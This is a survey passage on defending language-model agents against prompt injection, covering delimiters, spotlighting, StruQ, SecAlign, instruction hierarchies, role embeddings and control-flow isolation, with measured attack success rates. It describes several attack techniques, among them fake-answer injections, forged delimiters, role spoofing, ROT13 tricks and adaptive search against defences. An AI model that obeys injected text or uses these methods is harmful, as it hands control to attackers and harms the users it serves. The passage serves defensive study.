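A simple way to mark data is to put delimiters around it and tell the model not to follow instructions in the text between them. A 2023 course for developers by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng, made in partnership with OpenAI, recommended three backticks. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, objected that an attacker could defeat this in two ways, one of which is to type the backticks too, so that the data seems to end early. An application can prevent that attack by deleting backticks from the data or choosing random delimiters for every request.

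In the other attack, the attacker's text includes a short summary of itself, as if the model had already finished summarizing, and then makes a new request. When Willison tried this, the model carried it out. Deleting delimiters from the input or randomizing the real ones doesn't help, because the attacker's text contains no delimiters and stays inside the marked area.

Random delimiters solve the first problem. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calculates that if the software draws k characters at random from a set of N, the chance of guessing the delimiter is 1/Nᵏ. Five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million possibilities. Because the software draws a new delimiter for each request, a leaked one is useless by the next.

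Hines and colleagues also measured the effect of fixed delimiters. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, about 60% of their injections succeeded without a defence. A warning in the system prompt hardly changed that rate, but the warning and delimiters together cut it by about half. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because anyone who learns the system prompt can forge them and because better methods are almost as easy to add.

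### Spotlighting

Delimiters mark only the two ends of the data, so a sentence in the middle of a long contract may be thousands of tokens from either. Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, therefore spread the mark through the whole text. They call this family of methods spotlighting and count delimiting as its simplest variant. Hallam Paper's note would reach the model in one of these forms:

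| Variant | The note in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Please quote the invoice number.>>` |
| Datamarking | `Please^quote^the^invoice^number.` |
| Encoding, here in base64 | `UGxlYXNlIHF1b3RlIHRoZSBpbnZvaWNlIG51bWJlci4=` |

In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey the marked text.

To test this, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword was the whole reply. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, datamarking lowered the success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. When the model answered questions about them, the rate with datamarking was 8.0%. With encoding, the rate was 0.0% for summarization and 1.8% for question answering.

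Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered it sharply because the model made mistakes in decoding. GPT-4, a stronger model, did about as well with encoding as without it on most tasks. However, if the accounts assistant copies a datamarked supplier name into a tool call without removing the marks, the search will find nothing.

An attacker who knows the method can get around its simple versions. If the software only replaces spaces, an instruction without spaces receives no marks, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting random marks at random places between tokens. Encoding can even help the attacker. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original text. If an attacker submits an instruction already in ROT13, the defence will make it readable. Hines and colleagues recommend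 base64 instead, which they call a one-way transformation. Anyone can in fact decode base64, but encoding ordinary text with it almost never produces readable English.

Hines and colleagues say they don't know why spotlighting works. They suggest that the marks move the data to a different region of the model's internal representations, where it is harder to confuse with instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a less encouraging explanation for the results of tests in which Google's software inserted a marker into e-mails after every eight characters. The marks worked mainly by breaking the trigger phrases of known attacks into unusual tokens. If so, the model has not learned where the data is, and an attacker who finds a phrase that survives the breaks could still succeed.

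### StruQ

Spotlighting relies on a convention introduced in the prompt, whereas *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on the convention beforehand. Its design is based on parameterised queries and aims for a model with two separate inputs, one for the instruction and one for the data.

Their software marks the instruction, the data and the place for the answer with reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because one pass can create the string it should remove. If the forbidden string were AB, a single pass over AABB would leave AB. The right tokenizer settings could keep the markers out without changing the data. The filter also deletes pairs of hash signs, because attacks that used them to make fake headings had some success. This also removes the marks from second-level headings in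 Markdown documents.

Chen and colleagues left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example had a data part, they added another example's instruction to that part. Half of these additions began with a fake answer between invented delimiters, as in Willison's second attack. The correct output was always the answer to the real instruction.

They tested two small models on 208 tasks, with an injection that told the model to print a fixed word. The table shows how often it succeeded:

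| Attack | Llama-7B | With StruQ | Mistral-7B | With StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the genuine delimiters, then an instruction | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Attacks from a public competition | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Text that another language model improves step by step | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimized with the model's own gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

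The last attack uses gradients, which show how a change to each token would affect the output. Calculating them requires the model's weights, so a supplier could use this attack directly only against an open model.

Performance in ordinary use changed little. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, Llama's score rose from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

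StruQ did worst against attacks that adapt the injection to the task. The injected instructions in its training examples were unrelated to the task, such as a question about dinosaurs in a programming task. When another language model wrote injections against the StruQ models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the real instruction. The models had learned to ignore unrelated instructions, but not ones that seemed to belong to the task.

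### SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

Some of the same researchers attribute StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which rewards the right answer but uses no examples of wrong ones. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different ten-token answers, so making one of them more likely has little effect on most of the others, including the answer the attacker wants.

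Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore give the model two answers to each attacked prompt. The preferred answer, w, follows the real instruction, and the rejected answer, l, follows the injected one. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (g(w) − g(l)))

where g(y) is the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give answer y than it was before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. In their tests on Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected answer was about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

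The table shows the success rate of the strongest of three optimized attacks:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did not lower either model's AlpacaEval score. But AlpacaEval tests single answers, and a larger test found a serious cost for agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B and compared it with a revised version:

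| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web-navigation tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Success of gradient-based attacks outside AgentDojo | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show that it is a useful defence, since the model hardly did anything there. In training, the injection always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. An agent's system message often contains several instructions, and the user's request comes after them, so the model ignored the request and returned nothing.

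Chen and colleagues corrected this by putting about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. They also had the original model write both answers, so that the training would not teach it another model's style. The improvement over the undefended model on AgentDojo occurred only with Llama-3.3-70B, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop. With Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

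A model that ignores instructions in data might also fail to report them when it should, as with Hallam Paper's request to quote the invoice number. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to paraphrase commands. The undefended Llama paraphrased correctly 19.8% of the time, and Meta-SecAlign 78.9%. The training apparently made the model better at handling a command as text.

### Instruction hierarchy training

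StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only instructions from data. OpenAI's method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) ranks several sources and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. The paper compares a language model without this ranking to an operating system in which every program, including a stranger's, runs with full privileges. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that OpenAI first trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels. The 2026 paper's own method uses five levels and gives more serious violations more weight in training.

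Outsiders can't easily measure how much such training improves security or reduces ordinary accuracy, because OpenAI has not released its method or the same model without the training. In the SecAlign tests, a simple command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-4o mini, which reportedly has this training. The rate for SecAlign was 0%, but the models were too different for a fair comparison.

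*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models also learn the ranking from ordinary training conversations, since the assistant almost always follows the system prompt. Learning the ranking makes a wrong label more damaging. If a framework places Hallam Paper's note in a system message by mistake, the model will tend to give the supplier's text the priority meant for the developer's instructions. Role spoofing exploits the same weakness, because the model may follow the ranking perfectly and still be wrong about who is speaking.

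### Role information inside the model

A chat template marks the role only at the start of a message. A role embedding adds it to every token:

input vector = vector for the token + vector for its role

The word "approve" in an invoice would then have a different input vector from the same word in a bookkeeper's request. Datamarking also labels the whole text, but an attacker can type the caret it uses as a marker. The software adds the role vector inside the model according to the message's label, so no text in the invoice can remove or replace it.

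Edelman and colleagues attribute versions of this idea to Wu and colleagues (2025) and to Panickssery and Ackerman (2025). They also mention a 2026 design that processes each role in a separate stream. Zhan and colleagues cite another proposal, which gives instructions and data incompatible sets of tokens. The position gaps that Wang and colleagues tested on a small Llama model have a similar purpose, but they only separate one message from the next.

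According to Edelman and colleagues, studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams report better resistance to injections but don't test forged markers. That omission matters because a model may still follow a convincing forgery instead of the signal in the vectors. Role embeddings guarantee that the signal is present, but the model must learn in training how to use it. Adding them requires modifying and retraining the model, so a company that uses a provider's API can't do it.

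### Injection rates on commercial models

Commercial services combine several of these defences, so their published rates measure the whole service and not one method. Edelman and colleagues report, for instance, that Anthropic uses probes on the internal state of Claude Opus 5 to flag injected instructions.

In their tests of Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues also attacked four commercial models, with the injection inside a tool's output. The first three benchmarks in the table test agents, and SEP tests whether a model follows an extra instruction in the text it has to process. The table shows attack success rates:

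| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 22.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo | 20.4% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 2.3% |
| WASP, web navigation | 2.4% | 0% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| SEP | 37.4% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 74.6% |

The two newer models resisted almost every attack on the agent benchmarks, but on SEP they followed the extra instruction more than half the time, and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. This may be because developers have concentrated on agents, where an injection can do more harm. InjecAgent and AgentDojo also date from 2024, so developers have had time to train against the attacks in them.

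The low rates also depend on the attack. GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, carried out 47.8% of the attacker's tasks when Edelman and colleagues put their forged conversations into AgentDojo's office tasks. The tests used different models and selections of tasks, but the contrast with GPT-5's 0.2% is too large to ignore. The 0.2% applies to the attacks in the test, and the accounts department can't assume that a supplier will use one of those.

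### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks measures an average over texts that someone wrote before the defence existed. An attacker needs only one text that works and can keep trying. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An adaptive attacker sees which attempts come closest and improves them.

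Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way. They used automated methods that propose texts, score the results and build on the best ones, and they also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their results for the prompt-injection defences include these:

| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Automated adaptive attacks |
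|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | – | 71% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | – | Over 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

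StruQ failed in every case tested, usually because the attack imitated a system prompt. One example of an attack on prompt sandwiching presents the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own task. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the model does the attacker's task in order to fulfil that request. The human participants also found 265 working attacks on spotlighting alone. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together solved them all.

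The spotlighting result may not apply to all three variants. Nasr and colleagues describe a defence that puts special delimiters around text, which fits delimiting better than datamarking or encoding. Hines and colleagues had already advised against delimiting. The 95% figure does not measure datamarking or encoding, though nothing in the results suggests that either would withstand attack.

The experiments also favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack exists, however much effort it takes, so they allowed large amounts of computing power and gave the search access to the detectors' scores. Hallam Paper can't see the accounts assistant's internal scores and may learn only weeks later whether an invoice had any effect. But it could practise on its own copy of an open model or its own account with the same provider. Attempts against the company itself would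 leave traces, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal someone still refining an attack.

Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks, and the same is probably true of marking and training. But a 2% attack success rate on a public benchmark doesn't mean that a determined attacker will succeed only 2% of the time.

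### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

David C suggests treating a model as a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its authority. Developers can fix this fault in an ordinary program, but he regards language models as "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do after the model makes a mistake, using ordinary code that a prompt cannot override.

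The simplest rule he mentions, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Once the assistant has read Hallam Paper's invoice, it can do only what Hallam Paper is allowed to do, such as look up the status of its own invoices, and cannot pay anyone or open another supplier's records. The rule is easy to enforce in software, but it prevents every task in which the assistant reads a supplier's text and then acts on it with more authority than the supplier has.

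A more flexible design separates choosing actions from reading data. David C calls *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) one of the first major publications on this approach. Zhan and colleagues summarize it as isolating untrusted data from control flow, the order in which a program takes its steps.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks the assistant to prepare the payment for invoice 00417. A system of this kind could work as follows:

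1. A planning model receives the bookkeeper's request and the list of tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that gets the invoice, takes the amount and due date from it, looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's records, and prepares the payment.
2. A reading model receives the invoice. It has no tools and can return only a number and a date.
3. Ordinary code checks that the values have the right types and runs the program.

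Nothing Hallam Paper writes in the invoice can add a step, call another tool or change the bank account. The program is like the command in a parameterised query, and the amount is like the value. The guarantee depends on the software being correct, not on whether the reading model obeys the invoice. It would fail if the planning model read free text returned by the reading model, because that text could contain an instruction from the invoice.

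As with SQL, the guarantee doesn't make the values true. If the invoice contains a false amount of €7,240.50, the reading model will return a valid number and the program will prepare the wrong payment. A design that protects the sequence of actions therefore still needs checks on the data. For example, the code could compare the amount with the original order, or a bookkeeper could confirm every payment above a limit.

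The design also works poorly when the right action depends on the content of the text. *Meta-SecAlign* gives the example of an AgentDojo task in which the agent must read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment accordingly. A planning model can prepare for a new amount or a new date. If the notice also requires a deposit or lists a new bank account, the program has no step for it, and the system must stop or ask the user. If the user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions are in an e-mail, the planning model can plan almost nothing in advance. The developer can let the e-mail's content determine which of a few harmless actions the agent takes, but if it can trigger any action, the e-mail's author has the same power as the user.
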